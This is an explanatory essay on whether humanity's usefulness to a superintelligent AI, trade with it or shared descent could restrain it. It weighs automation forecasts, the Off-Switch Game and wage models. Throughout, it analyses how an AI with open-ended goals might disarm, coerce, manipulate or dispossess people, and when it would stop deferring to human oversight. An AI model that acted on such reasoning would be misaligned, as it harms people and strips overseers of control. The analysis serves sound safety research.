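# Can mutual dependence or a shared evolutionary history restrain a superintelligent agent?

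## What it would mean for dependence or kinship to restrain a superintelligence

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans at almost every cognitive task. AI safety researchers ask what would keep such a system from killing people, ruling them or taking the resources they live on. Much of their work is on shaping the AI's goals. Another possible restraint is the AI's relationship with humanity. An AI that runs on chips people make and power stations people maintain has a reason to keep those people alive. An AI that learned most of what it knows from human writing is a kind of descendant of humanity, and might not harm people for that reason.

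Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, give the strongest short version of the argument from need. They write that people are "as fundamental to AI’s existence as oxygen-producing plants are to ours", though they qualify this for a fully automated economy. The comparison is useful partly because it shows how limited the protection from being needed can be. People's need for plants gives them a reason to preserve plant life as a whole, but it protects very few individual plants, since people still clear forests and breed crops to suit themselves.

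Restraint here means anything that reliably keeps a capable agent from killing, coercing or impoverishing people. An AI that leaves people alone this year only because it is busy elsewhere is not restrained. Two parties are mutually dependent when each would lose something it values if the other stopped cooperating. Their losses can be very unequal. For example, people might rely on an AI to run their hospitals and food supply, while the AI relies on people only for a few months of repairs.

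### Why an AI would need restraining

The worry depends on an AI having an open-ended goal, meaning one that is never finished, not on the AI being hostile. A system that tries to prove as many theorems as possible and one that tries to maximise a shipping firm's profits have different goals, but both do better with more computing power, electricity and money, and both do worse if someone switches them off. Agents with different final goals tend to pursue the same intermediate ones because those help with nearly any goal, a tendency called instrumental convergence. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in August 2025 that smart AI agents would quickly develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control, as Futurism's *Mommy Issues* reported.

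People stand in the way of such an agent because they occupy land, burn fuel and control its off switch. Competition for resources could harm them even without a fight. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2026, a repost of his 2024 essay), the economics writer Noah Smith describes a scenario in which AI becomes so valuable that its owners bid up the price of energy until ordinary people cannot afford fuel or even food.

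Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told TIME in 2024 that it is a fallacy that an intelligent system wants to take control. He argued that humans have a drive to dominate because they evolved in hierarchical groups, while orangutans live mostly alone and lack it. This is a fair reply to the claim that intelligence produces a desire to dominate, but instrumental convergence doesn't depend on that desire. A theorem prover with no desire to dominate anyone would still have a reason to acquire more computers, because it could prove more theorems with them.

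LeCun's better point is that people set an AI's goals, so they could choose goals that can be completed. An AI tasked with booking one flight has little use for extra resources. How much restraint an AI needs therefore depends on how open-ended its goals turn out to be. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, a game-theoretic treatment of the question, makes this explicit in a "premise of insatiable goals", which has two parts. The first is that more resources promote almost any open-ended goal, which the arguments for instrumental convergence support. The second is that as the AI grows more capable, the value of an extra unit of resources to the AI, relative to its value to people, increases without limit. Mohseni assumes the second part and grants that the premise could be false.

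None of this depends on whether an AI has wishes or feelings. For Mohseni's model, it is enough that an AI behaves as though it had goals, and that these may not be the ones its developers meant to give it. Mohseni cites earlier research that observed both.

### Surviving, staying free and being better off

The weakest form of restraint means that people survive. A stronger form also leaves them free to choose their governments and their work, and to refuse what the AI asks. A still stronger form also leaves them better off than the pre-AI baseline, which is their level of welfare before the AI existed.

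Some of these outcomes can occur without the others. An AI might keep people comfortable and richer than before but leave them unfree by deciding everything for them. In Smith's energy market, people go hungry even though nobody coerces them.

Forced labour is the clearest case of survival without the other two. A plantation owner whose income comes from enslaved workers would face ruin if they all stopped working, so he has a reason to feed and house them. But he has no reason to provide more than keeps them working, or to free them, since free workers could leave or bargain for wages. His dependence gives him a motive for coercion, because he needs the work and so takes away the workers' power to withhold it. Even their survival is poorly protected, since he needs a workforce and has little reason to keep a particular worker alive if he can replace that worker cheaply.

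In Mohseni's model, an AI can also peacefully leave people worse off than if they had never met it. If the AI gives no weight to human welfare and has nearly all the bargaining power, people get whichever is larger, the amount that keeps them working or what they would have if talks broke down. Either can be less than they had before the AI, even if the AI depends on them completely. Both sides may still prefer such an agreement to a breakdown.

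Mohseni chooses the pre-AI baseline because the hope is that people gain from the relationship, but notes that using a standard of fair division would change the verdict on some outcomes. If an AI multiplied the world's wealth a thousandfold and people ended up slightly richer, they would be better off than the pre-AI baseline, but many would still call the split unfair.

### Leverage and care

Leverage or care could restrain a capable agent. Leverage is the ability to make another party worse off, either by withholding something it needs or by harming it. Examples include a strike and a credible threat to destroy data centres. Care is the weight human welfare has in an agent's own goals, whether or not humans are useful to it.

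Care is narrower than alignment, which is the degree to which an AI's goals match human interests in general. An AI that wants a stable electricity grid is aligned with people to that extent, even if it wants the grid only for its own computers. Care is the part of alignment that matters here, because an AI that cared about people would still favour them after its interests and theirs had diverged.

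The argument from dependence is that humans would have leverage over a superintelligence because they could withhold something it needs. Shared descent by itself gives humans no such leverage, since an AI that learned from human writing already has that writing. Kinship could therefore restrain the AI only if the AI cared about humans, just as parents who can neither supply anything their grown child needs nor punish the child can rely only on the child's affection.

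An agent that does not care about people will leave them alone only if what it gains from them, plus what it would lose in a conflict with them, exceeds what it would gain by taking their resources.

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose an AI that held all the world's resources and had people's full cooperation could produce 100 units a year of whatever it wants. Without people it would produce 85, so their cooperation adds 15. It would lose 10 units in a conflict. People need a fifth of the resources to live as well as they did before the AI, and the AI could use that fifth to produce 20 units.

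- If the AI leaves people their fifth, it keeps four-fifths of the resources and full cooperation, and produces 80.
- If it takes everything, it produces 85 and loses 10 to the conflict, which leaves 75.

So the AI leaves people alone, because 15 plus 10 is more than 20. Suppose it could first disarm people, so that it would lose nothing in a conflict. Taking everything would then yield 85, compared with 80 for leaving people alone, and the restraint would be gone even though people are just as useful as before.

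Passing this test does not guarantee a good outcome, because the AI has more than two options. If people would keep working on a twentieth of the resources, the AI does best by leaving them only that much, as a plantation owner would, which gives it 95. Whether people could hold out for a fifth depends on their bargaining position. The comparison shows only that the AI would rather concede the fifth than fight.

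An AI that cares about people counts their welfare as part of its own payoff. In the version where the AI loses nothing by fighting, it gives up 5 units by leaving people their fifth. If it values their welfare at more than 5 units, it leaves them alone even if they have no leverage over it. A small amount of care is enough when the AI gives up little by leaving people alone, and the amount required rises with what it gives up.

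### Who expects what

The main positions differ over which of these would do the restraining.

One group expects people to stay needed. Smith argues that people could keep well-paid work even if AI beat them at every task, as long as something limits the amount of AI without limiting people. According to Mohseni, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects people to keep an edge over AI because they care about one another. Mohseni also quotes the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who says that where machines complement human work, people "remain indispensable for value creation and retain bargaining power".

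LeCun told TIME that AI systems "will be subservient to us. We set their goals". In a more recent conversation, *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he said that even if AI systems become better than people at scientific research, "we will still be their boss". Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, shows that he had not softened this view by October 2026. By contrast, according to Mohseni, the economist Robin Hanson thinks that what matters most is a law all parties accept, under which humans could live on retirement income from what they own.

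For Hinton, restraint depends on whether AIs care about people. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *‘They’re going to be much smarter than us’* quotes him as saying that people must make sure that when AIs are more powerful and smarter, "they still care about us". The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Mohseni groups with Hinton, argues that a machine that aims to satisfy human preferences, but is uncertain what they are, "will defer to human control actions".

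These camps are only approximate. Smith assumes that humans own the AI and collect its profits, and one of his stated worries is that this ownership could end. His argument is mainly about wages and bears only indirectly on restraining an independent agent.

LeCun and Hinton are closer than their public quarrel suggests. Egan reported for CNN that Hinton says keeping AI submissive will not work, because systems much smarter than people will find ways around the controls. LeCun answered that Hinton's proposal was a simplified version of his own, which builds guardrails into the system. According to The Decoder, his examples include both subservience to humans and empathy. Mohseni seems to misread LeCun by counting him among those who expect a good outcome whatever the AI cares about. The subservience LeCun describes is something engineers put into the AI's goals, so it is a form of alignment,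 and it fails if the engineers fail. His actual disagreement with Hinton is about how hard that engineering is.

### What it takes for restraint to last

It is easy to show that people have leverage over today's AI systems, but this is little evidence that they could restrain a superintelligence, because AI capability may keep growing after it passes the human level. Mohseni therefore asks that the relationship between people and AI stay good for people at every point as capability rises. This strict standard is reasonable because a single lapse could leave people unable to restore the earlier relationship.

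In the earlier example, the restraint can lapse with no visible change in how useful people are. If the AI becomes ten times as productive, it can produce 1,000 units. People's cooperation is still worth 15 per cent of that, or 150 units, and the fifth of the resources that people need would yield the AI 200. If the damage people can do has not grown, the AI would still lose only 10 units from it. Keeping people's cooperation and avoiding the damage are then worth 160 units together, which is less than 200, so the AI does better by taking everything. If the damage had also grown tenfold, to 100 units, the restraint would have held as before.

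Capability therefore matters because it changes these proportions, sometimes in people's favour. If better technology let people live as well as before on a tenth of the resources, the AI would gain only 100 by taking that tenth, and even a fixed threat of 10, together with the value of their work, would be enough to restrain it. But an AI that learns to do what people do needs their cooperation less. Once it can do everything they do, it doesn't need them at all, and if it also doesn't care about them, only the cost of conflict is left to restrain it.

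Care has to pass the same test. An AI that treats people well while it is weak must keep doing so when it could stop without risk to itself, and so must its successors and copies.

Whether the proportions will rise or fall is an empirical question that no model can settle. Mohseni assumes that as AI grows more capable, it depends less on people, and the harm they can do shrinks relative to what the AI can produce. Mohseni gives reasons for both assumptions, including AI that can do all human work and robots that could run the whole supply chain for computing without people, but does not derive them. Mohseni also allows that the AI's dependence on people need not end if new tasks for them keep appearing.

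## What AI systems need from people, and how that need could end

Today's AI systems depend on people completely. People mine the raw materials, make the chips, build and run the power stations, lay the cables and replace the parts that fail. Richards and colleagues rested much of their 2023 case that AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction on these facts. Apart from their claims about evolution and past extinctions, the argument has four premises:

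1. AI systems cannot maintain themselves without human inputs.
2. People provide the energy, raw materials, chips and networks that AI runs on, so AI does not compete with them for resources.
3. A superintelligence would presumably recognise its dependence and try to preserve humanity.
4. An AI could do without people only in a fully automated economy. That is a long way off, because robotics advances more slowly than software, and each major step towards it would give people a chance to intervene.

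The first premise is true of every current system. The second is only partly true, because a supplier can still compete with its customer. For example, people may run a power station that serves both a town and a data centre, which compete for the same electricity.

The third premise is weaker. An AI that recognises its dependence has a reason to keep people alive for now, and an equally good reason to replace them. A manufacturer with only one supplier of a vital part pays that supplier on time while it looks for another. If an AI wants to keep running, depending on people who can switch it off is a risk, which it can reduce by helping to automate their work.

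So the argument rests mainly on the fourth premise, as Richards and colleagues acknowledge. They grant that if every step from mining to cable-laying were fully automated, along with the logistics, a superintelligent AI might decide that people are superfluous and kill them, but they don't expect such an economy in the foreseeable future. Even if they are right, the argument supports only the conclusion that humanity would survive, since an AI could preserve humanity and still rule it.

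The chances to intervene that Richards and colleagues call checkpoints protect people only if people use them. At a checkpoint, people restrain the builders of AI, and the AI's need for people does not restrain anyone. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, gives a reason to doubt that people would stop. If one American state banned the robots, the factories would move to a neighboring state, and if the United States gave them up while China did not, China would soon have the much larger industrial base.

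The steps may also be hard to see. Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation organisation METR expects a period in which robots and AI systems do most of the work and nobody is sure how replaceable the remaining human workers are. She wrote this at the start of 2026 in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence.

### Needing a cool planet

The chemist James Lovelock, who proposed that living things regulate the Earth's climate, described a different need in *Novacene* (2019). He expected electronic beings that think far faster than people, and he thought they would want to keep organic life going, at least at first, because it helps cool the planet. The sun is slowly getting hotter, and plants, algae and microbes offset some of the warming by taking carbon dioxide out of the air. An overheated planet would be as bad for machines as for animals.

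If Lovelock is right, the machines have a reason to protect forests and ocean algae, which help cool the planet. People do little to cool it and currently heat it by burning fuel, so an AI with this motive might well want fewer people or want to close their factories. Lovelock compared how such beings would see people to how people see plants in a garden.

A very capable AI might not need to protect even the biosphere. The sun brightens by only about 1 per cent in 100 million years, so the AI would have plenty of time to build sunshades or move its computers into space. Its own waste heat and pollution would be more pressing in the near term, but it could deal with those by engineering.

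### How far the supply chain still needs people

An AI's independence is the fraction of its full output that it could produce with no human contribution. In the earlier example, the AI produced 100 units with people's cooperation and 85 without it, so its independence was 0.85.

Machines can do most of the work and still have no independence from people, as Cotra shows with the example of farming in a later Planned Obsolescence post. She estimates that without tractors and other machines, harvests would probably fall by well over 90 per cent. But without people, the machines would stand idle and harvests would fall by 100 per cent, so the independence of farm machinery is 0.

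She then defines three further thresholds. Machines reach "adequacy" in a sector when they can first make any progress in it without people. They reach "parity" when removing the machines would slow the sector more than removing the people would. At "supremacy", output would rise if people left, because supervising and feeding them takes more resources than they contribute.

AI systems have advanced furthest in AI research. Binder reports that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. But if the researchers still catch errors that would otherwise stop a project, the AI's independence from them could be close to 0 even though it writes nearly all the code. Cotra thinks that if AI agents replaced every human researcher today, they would probably get stuck, and progress would stop within weeks. However, she would not be "totally shocked" to learn that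 AI had already reached adequacy in research.

Rapid recent progress in AI has changed some forecasts. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research raises the estimated chance of fully automated AI research and development by the end of 2028 from around 15 per cent to a bit below 30 per cent.

Chipmaking depends on people's knowledge as well as their manual labor. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, debate a thought experiment of Lee's. Suppose everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappeared, but the machines and textbooks remained. Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things about particular machines that nobody has written down.

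Cotra replies that AI companies can train their systems on those tasks, and have a reason to because chip supply limits their growth. She also argues that a sufficiently capable AI could learn the tasks as a newcomer would, by reading, experimenting and making mistakes. If companies do train AI on these tasks, people could lose leverage without anyone taking it from them, because a chipmaker would be paid for selling its know-how while everyone shared the loss of bargaining power.

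**Mining.** Binder calculates that mining would make up only about 1 per cent of a fully automated economy's output, so even a large rise in its cost would barely slow growth. Lee points out that if a part needs metal from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be there to do what the machines cannot. Both can be right, because an industry can be a small share of the economy and still be essential. If nobody mined the quartz that chipmakers turn into silicon wafers, chip production would eventually stop.

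An AI could in principle know how to run the grid and still depend on people because they had never handed over the job. Cotra gives the example of power stations that humans still build and maintain. If those humans died suddenly, the AI would have to build and deploy repair robots before the electricity failed.

Robot factories need people too. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that making 10 million humanoid robots a year would take about 40,000 construction workers to build the plants and 40,000 to 120,000 staff to run them. Those figures leave out the people who make the components, but they are still small for a programme that would raise output about 600-fold from its 2025 level.

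Lee expects repair to keep needing people. Much of the work is awkward and scattered, like climbing a telephone pole to replace a fibre cable or joining fibres in a crawl space. Robots add to this work when they break down. A robot that has to go back to the factory every week with a worn elbow motor creates more work for people, unless other robots can fix it.

### What robots can do in 2026

Most of this physical work depends on robots that can work in places built for people. Machines that repeat one movement are already common. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, the world's stock of industrial robots reached 5 million in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier. The federation expects steady rather than explosive growth in installations, from over 600,000 in 2025 to 806,000 in 2029.

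General-purpose robots are far fewer. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025, mostly for research and marketing. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* puts Chinese shipments alone at about 18,000 that year, with 62,500 expected in 2026. The 2025 figures don't match, so the counts are rough. Sellers (2026), in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*, reports that shipments quadrupled this year but most humanoids are still in laboratories and showrooms.

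The humanoid robots that do work in factories do simple jobs slowly. City News Service describes a Chinese car-parts workshop where humanoids load components with a success rate above 98 per cent. They take 35 to 40 seconds per piece, compared with about 15 for a skilled worker, and needed some 15,000 practice grasps before they could hold the parts steadily. The same report estimates that such robots are at least eight years away from doing wiring, welding and painting. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* reports that a humanoid made by Figure loaded 90,000 metal parts over eleven months at BMW's plant in South Carolina. The robot did nothing else in that time, and the people around it handled whatever fell outside its task.

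Less orderly places are harder still for robots. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that in Figure's own tests, its robots completed 56 per cent of trials in 30 homes they had not seen before, doing chores such as folding towels and making beds. That is progress in handling unfamiliar surroundings, but a power station could not rely on a repairer that fails almost half the time.

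The obstacle could be the robot's body or its control software. Binder thinks hardware has not been the bottleneck for decades, because people have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s. If a machine can do skilled work under human control, it could do the same work under an equally skilled AI. Lee thought robot bodies, especially the hands, were well short of what is needed. But according to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*, the best robot hands now match or surpass human dexterity, which is evidence against his claim about hands.

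The same article also supports his worry about reliability. A robot that can do a task once is much easier to build than one that can do it hundreds of times a day for years, and reliability is even harder to achieve in a greasy kitchen or outdoors. Mechanical arms that handle radioactive materials do not resolve this worry, because human crews maintain them.

### When AI could sustain itself

Cotra's test for full independence is whether AI systems could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human died. The systems would have to do more than keep existing infrastructure running, because they would need to build new chip factories and find new materials as old ones ran out. She thinks AI might pass the test within five years and is more likely than not to pass it within ten. Lee puts the chance of AI passing within 20 years at less than 10 per cent. His median estimate is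 50 years, and he allows a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

Cotra expects that once AI systems take over AI research, they will soon produce successors that can learn other fields, such as mining or electrical engineering, from far less data than today's systems need. The remaining work would mostly be installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to operate. Lee's forecast comes from watching delivery robots and self-driving cars, which took years to spread after they seemed to work.

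Binder asks how fast an economy could grow once AI could do all human work. He uses the American government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Today extra factories are of little use without workers to staff them. If factories could also make robot workers, almost all output could go into more factories and robots. Binder finds that, with no new technology beyond the AI, production would then double roughly every year, or in well under two years once he allows for construction delays.

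Getting started would take longer, because almost none of the robots exist. In Binder's model of the transition, overall production takes several years to double, and electricity generation takes about four years to double. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought describe a similar path in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), from AI directing human workers, to robot factories that need no human labour, to very small machines that can build almost anything.

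These calculations show that a shortage of materials or money would probably not keep AI dependent on people for long. They do not show when robots will be good enough to replace people, because Binder assumes that AI able to do all remote work could also do physical work. In his example, a $30,000 robot pays for itself in six weeks by replacing a worker paid $30 an hour. To do that, it would have to work around the clock for 1,000 hours, and do the work as well as a person. Figure's robot at BMW took eleven months to work about 1,250 hours on a single task.

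Much of the disagreement about dates comes from different estimates of how many robots an AI would need. Denain and Rivière estimate that if robots suddenly became very useful at the end of 2027, manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. The main limit is the supply of reducers, the precision gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. If a few million general-purpose robots are enough, as Cotra suggests, their numbers fit her figure of ten years. Even 10 million a year would be slow if an AI needed the 100 million to a billion robots that Lee has in mind, although Denain and Rivière's estimate doesn't account for robots helping to build more robots.

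Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. Shipments quadrupled in 2026, but this is weak evidence while most buyers want the machines for demonstrations. Robots that go for months without human repair would be a better sign, and so far Lee's caution about that looks justified. It is much less clear that this caution justifies a figure of 50 years. The Hindustan Times reports that the cost of Unitree's humanoids fell by 72 per cent between 2023 and 2025. Lee also drew his comparisons from products with thin margins, whereas chipmakers and AI companies have a great deal to gain from automating their suppliers.

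### How many people, and on what terms

Even if Lee is right that AI will need people for another 50 years, it would not necessarily need most of them. Cotra guesses, and Lee did not dispute, that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems. That is at most about 1 per cent of humanity. If the number were 50 million and each of them relied on ten others for food, schooling and care, the total would be 550 million, or about one person in fifteen.

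An AI can therefore depend completely on people while needing very few of them. If machines do 99 per cent of every job but stop unless people do the last 1 per cent, independence is 0, and killing all humans would be suicidal for the AI. But the AI could lose most of humanity without losing any output. Cotra says it "really matters" whether the AI needs a million people or a thousand, because a thousand people might be willing accomplices or prisoners.

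An AI's need for some workers could also protect other people. The necessary workers are scattered over mines, ports and power stations around the world, and an AI could hardly kild their neighbours and expect them to keep working. While many jobs remain vital, people who don't do them therefore have some protection. Growth could also increase the number of workers needed for a time. Binder estimates that if one task in 20 still needed humans, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of them, because workers from all the other tasks would move into that one. At that point the economy would have work for nearly everyone, but he expects AI to have automated the remaining tasks by then.

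The other gap in the argument concerns consent. An AI that needs people's labour could get it by paying, deceiving or threatening them. Richards and colleagues consider whether an AI could manipulate people into building power stations for it. They propose teaching people to recognise manipulation, much as companies train staff to spot fraudulent emails. This may help against today's systems, but it is a weak defence against an AI far more capable than the people it targets.

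Cotra describes workers wearing head-mounted cameras and earpieces through which an AI tells them what to do. Lee agrees that such workers could sustain an AI-run society a decade or more before robots could, though he thinks it would take tens of millions of people and hopes they would refuse. These workers would need no expertise, which would make them easier to control. A chip engineer with unique knowledge is hard to coerce because an overseer cannot easily tell an honest mistake from sabotage. Someone following simple instructions, such as which valve to turn, is easier to check and replace. The AI could therefore take over people's expertise first and leave them the work that gives them the least leverage.

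Binder sees the same danger in human governments. He argues that states' need for citizens as taxpayers and soldiers has helped keep rulers accountable. Rulers who live on oil revenue can already ignore their people, and full automation could put every government in that position. Oil states still need workers to run the wells, so they are a fair guide to what happens when a powerful party needs a small workforce but not a whole population.

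Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, reaches a compatible result with a mathematical model. In his simulations, even when humans and AI supply each other's needs, one can still come to dominate the other if governance is too weak. However, the model assumes that governance is stabilising, so this result mostly illustrates the point and adds little independent support.

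### Needing to know what people want

People also supply AI with information. Figure's robots completed 56 per cent of their household trials when their model was trained on the company's dataset of human behaviour, and 9 per cent when it was trained without it. But once the company has recorded that behaviour, it can copy the recording to every robot it makes, so this need may not last.

A more durable need would be knowledge of people's preferences. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues analysed this need in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), a simple model of a robot and a human. The robot's only aim is to do well by the human. It has a plan, and the human knows whether the plan is good, but the robot does not. The robot can carry out the plan, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

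Suppose the plan is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and that switching off is worth 0.

- If the robot acts at once, it can expect 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- If it waits, the human allows the plan when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so it can expect 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Waiting is better by 4 because the human prevents the bad outcome. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors prove more generally that a robot with this aim never loses by deferring to a human who always chooses correctly, and that it strictly gains whenever it is unsure whether the plan is good or bad. The robot therefore leaves the off switch alone without being forced, because deferring serves its own aim.

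The gain from waiting shrinks as the robot learns. At a probability of 0.99, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting 9.9, so the gain has fallen from 4 to 0.1. Even a small drawback to waiting, such as a delay, would now outweigh it.

Human error makes this worse. Suppose the human makes the wrong choice 5 per cent of the time, whether the plan is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 5.5 in the first case, still far more than the 2 from acting. In the second it is worth 9.4, less than the 9.8 from acting, so the robot would do better to ignore the human. With these payoffs, the robot should defer only while the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. A superintelligence that knew people well would often be less likely to be wrong than the human.

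Larger possible losses can restore the AI's reason to defer. If the plan had a 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000 instead of 10, acting would have an expected value of −0.1, while waiting for a human who always chose correctly would have an expected value of 9.9. So a confident AI might stop asking about routine matters but still ask before doing something it could not undo. That depends on the AI accurately estimating the small chance of disaster, and an AI that was wrongly certain its plan was safe would see no reason to ask.

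The model also assumes that the robot already cares about people, since it defers because its payoff is the human's payoff. The argument from dependence was supposed to work without that assumption. An AI that only wanted to prove theorems would learn nothing useful from a person's objection except that the person might try to stop it, so it would see the off switch only as a danger.

Even an AI that cares about people needs to know what they want more than it needs them to be able to switch it off. It could ask them, weigh their answers and then decide for itself, so people would be consulted but would not be in control. But it might never finish learning what they want, because their wishes keep changing as they have children and try new ways of living.

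## Whether trade would still give a superintelligence a reason to keep people

An AI that could do every human job better than people might still gain by leaving some of those jobs to them, because of comparative advantage. The economist David Ricardo used this principle in the early nineteenth century to explain trade between countries. A producer has a comparative advantage in whatever it can make by giving up less than other producers would, so even someone who is worst at everything has one.

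Suppose that in an hour an AI can make 1,000 designs or 100 units of food, while a person can make one design or one unit of food. The AI is far better at both, but it gives up 10 designs for each unit of food it makes, while the person gives up only one. If the AI trades the person 5 designs for a unit of food, it gives up half as many designs as it would by making the food itself, and the person gets 5 designs for an hour's work instead of one. Both gain from trading at any rate between 1 and 10 designs per unit of food.

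However, the person's hour is never worth more than 10 designs to the AI, and keeping the person alive for that hour takes land and energy that the AI could use itself. Suppose the same land and energy would run the AI for an extra minute, in which it makes about 17 designs. If nobody can stop it, the AI then does better by taking the land and energy than by trading at any price. If the land and energy would run it for only 30 seconds, it would make about 8 designs. Trading would then be better for the AI only if the person accepted a price below about 1.7 designs. At a price of 5 designs, the AI would gain only 5 from the trade, less than the 8 it would get by taking the land and energy.

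The result depends on what the AI gets better at. The table covers a case in which the person's land and energy would run the AI for 30 seconds.

| What the AI can make in an hour | The most a person's hour is worth to it | What the person's land and energy would yield it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 designs or 100 units of food | 10 designs | 8 designs |
| 10,000 designs or 1,000 units of food | 10 designs | 83 designs |
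| 10,000 designs or 100 units of food | 100 designs | 83 designs |

If an AI gets ten times better at everything, an hour of the person's work is still worth 10 designs to it, because it must still give up 10 designs to make a unit of food. But it could now make 83 designs with the person's land and energy, so it has a reason to take that land and energy. If it gets ten times better only at design, the person's hour becomes worth ten times as many designs to it, and trade can continue.

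In all these cases, the AI can gain more from trading with a person than from taking the person's land and energy only if the person gets more food out of them than the AI would. Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee this, because it depends on what each producer gives up to make food instead of designs, not on how much each can make from the same resources.

### Smith's argument from scarce computing

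In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Noah Smith argues that people can still have well-paid work because AI needs computing power and people do not. While computing power is scarce, its owners will use it where it earns most and leave other work to people. His argument relies on AI being unable to turn people's land and energy into more AI.

In his example, the same computing could provide either an hour of medical care worth $1,000 or engineering work worth $2,000. A human doctor provides care worth $200 an hour. The AI is five times better as a doctor, but using it as one would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering, so the human gets the job.

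Smith denies that cheaper computing would end this. More AI makes society richer, and a richer society spends more on whatever AI does best, which raises the cost of using AI for anything else. He suggests that if income per person reached $10 million a year, rich people would readily pay $2,000 for a doctor's appointment.

He makes an exception for an energy market in which AI's owners outbid ordinary people for fuel and food. This could happen if producing more computing required only energy. He gives two milder precedents. Agribusiness uses most of the Colorado River's water, which sometimes leaves nearby households short, and historians think growing cash crops worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s.

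Smith doubts that the exception will apply soon, because turning energy into computing is hard. The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, a pattern known as Rock's Law, while energy prices have changed little. He infers that something other than energy limits the supply of chips. He also expects governments to step in before people starve. In his introduction to the 2026 repost, he recommends laws to stop data centres from using too much land and energy.

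This is a good argument about an economy in which people own the AI and governments can enforce limits on it, but a much weaker reason to expect restraint from a superintelligence acting for itself. Rock's Law describes factories that people design and build, and an AI that could automate the whole supply chain might remove the bottlenecks. Even if chips stayed scarce, the AI could use land and energy for other things, such as robots and mines. Only the legal limits would then protect people's share, and only if someone could enforce them against the AI.

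### Why the cost of computing caps wages

Smith shows that people could have work, but not what it would pay. The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models this for the long run, on two assumptions:

1. For every kind of useful work, there is eventually some finite amount of computing that can do it. This includes physical work, with machines that the computers control.
2. The total amount of computing keeps growing without limit.

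The first assumption is his definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that could do any job, even if using it for some jobs would not be worth the cost.

Restrepo then divides work into two kinds, bottleneck and supplementary. Work is a bottleneck if output cannot grow indefinitely unless the amount of that work also grows or its price rises without limit. He thinks the bottlenecks likely include producing food and energy, running logistics, doing science and keeping order. Work is supplementary if the economy can keep growing while the amount of it stays fixed. He suggests the arts, hospitality, judging court cases and perhaps academic economics as examples.

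In the model, AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, possibly alongside people. That includes growing food, because if only people grew it, the supply would stay fixed while everything else multiplied, and the shortage would hold back the whole economy. Ricardo's principle might seem to imply that AI and people would each specialise instead. Restrepo notes that the result is consistent with Ricardo, because when one trading partner is very large, it can end up making both goods and setting the price.

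Once AI can add to any bottleneck work, a person doing that work is worth only the computing they save. Restrepo's formula for the wage is:

wage = output per unit of computing × units of computing needed to replace the person

If replacing an hour of someone's work takes 100 units of computing and each unit produces $1 of output, the wage is $100 an hour. It stays at $100 even if the world's computing grows a millionfold, because the extra computing doesn't make the person harder to replace.

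People in supplementary work can earn less than this cap but not more. In Smith's example, an hour of a doctor's work is worth $200. Replacing it would take a fifth of the computing, and that fifth could earn $400 in engineering. The doctor keeps her job because the computing earns more in engineering than it would by replacing her. If an hour of her work became worth more than $400, AI would take it over.

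Wages can therefore stay decent while people's share of total income falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10^18 operations per second and that the world's computers could eventually perform 10^54. On those figures, 8 billion brains would provide less than one part in 10^26 of total computing power.

Restrepo also proves that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AGI. If they earned less, some of them could set up a zone without AGI, work as people did before, and produce more than they were earning outside it. The proof requires that skill and computing are the only scarce resources. If the zone also needs land or energy, it has to compete with the AGI economy for them. He thinks the danger is limited, partly because AGI would help expand the supply of both, and partly because people own the land and would collect the rent. But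 a superintelligence might not respect that ownership.

Even where these wages are good, they give an AI little reason to keep the people who earn them. In Restrepo's long-run formula, total output is what the computing produces plus what people produce, and people receive everything they produce as wages. If everyone stopped working, the owner of the computing would earn as much as before, so an AI that owned it would lose nothing. People could hold wages down so that the AI gained something from hiring them, but the gain would be a vanishing fraction of its output. Restrepo ends by observing that "in the AGI world, we would not be missed", whereas the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today.

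### The path to full automation

Restrepo's guarantee about total wages may also be too optimistic for the years before AI can do everything. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, simulate four possible paths:

- In the business-as-usual path, output grows by about 2 per cent a year and total wages rise with it.
- In the baseline AGI path, AI can do every task within 20 years. Wages grow slightly at first, then collapse before automation is complete.
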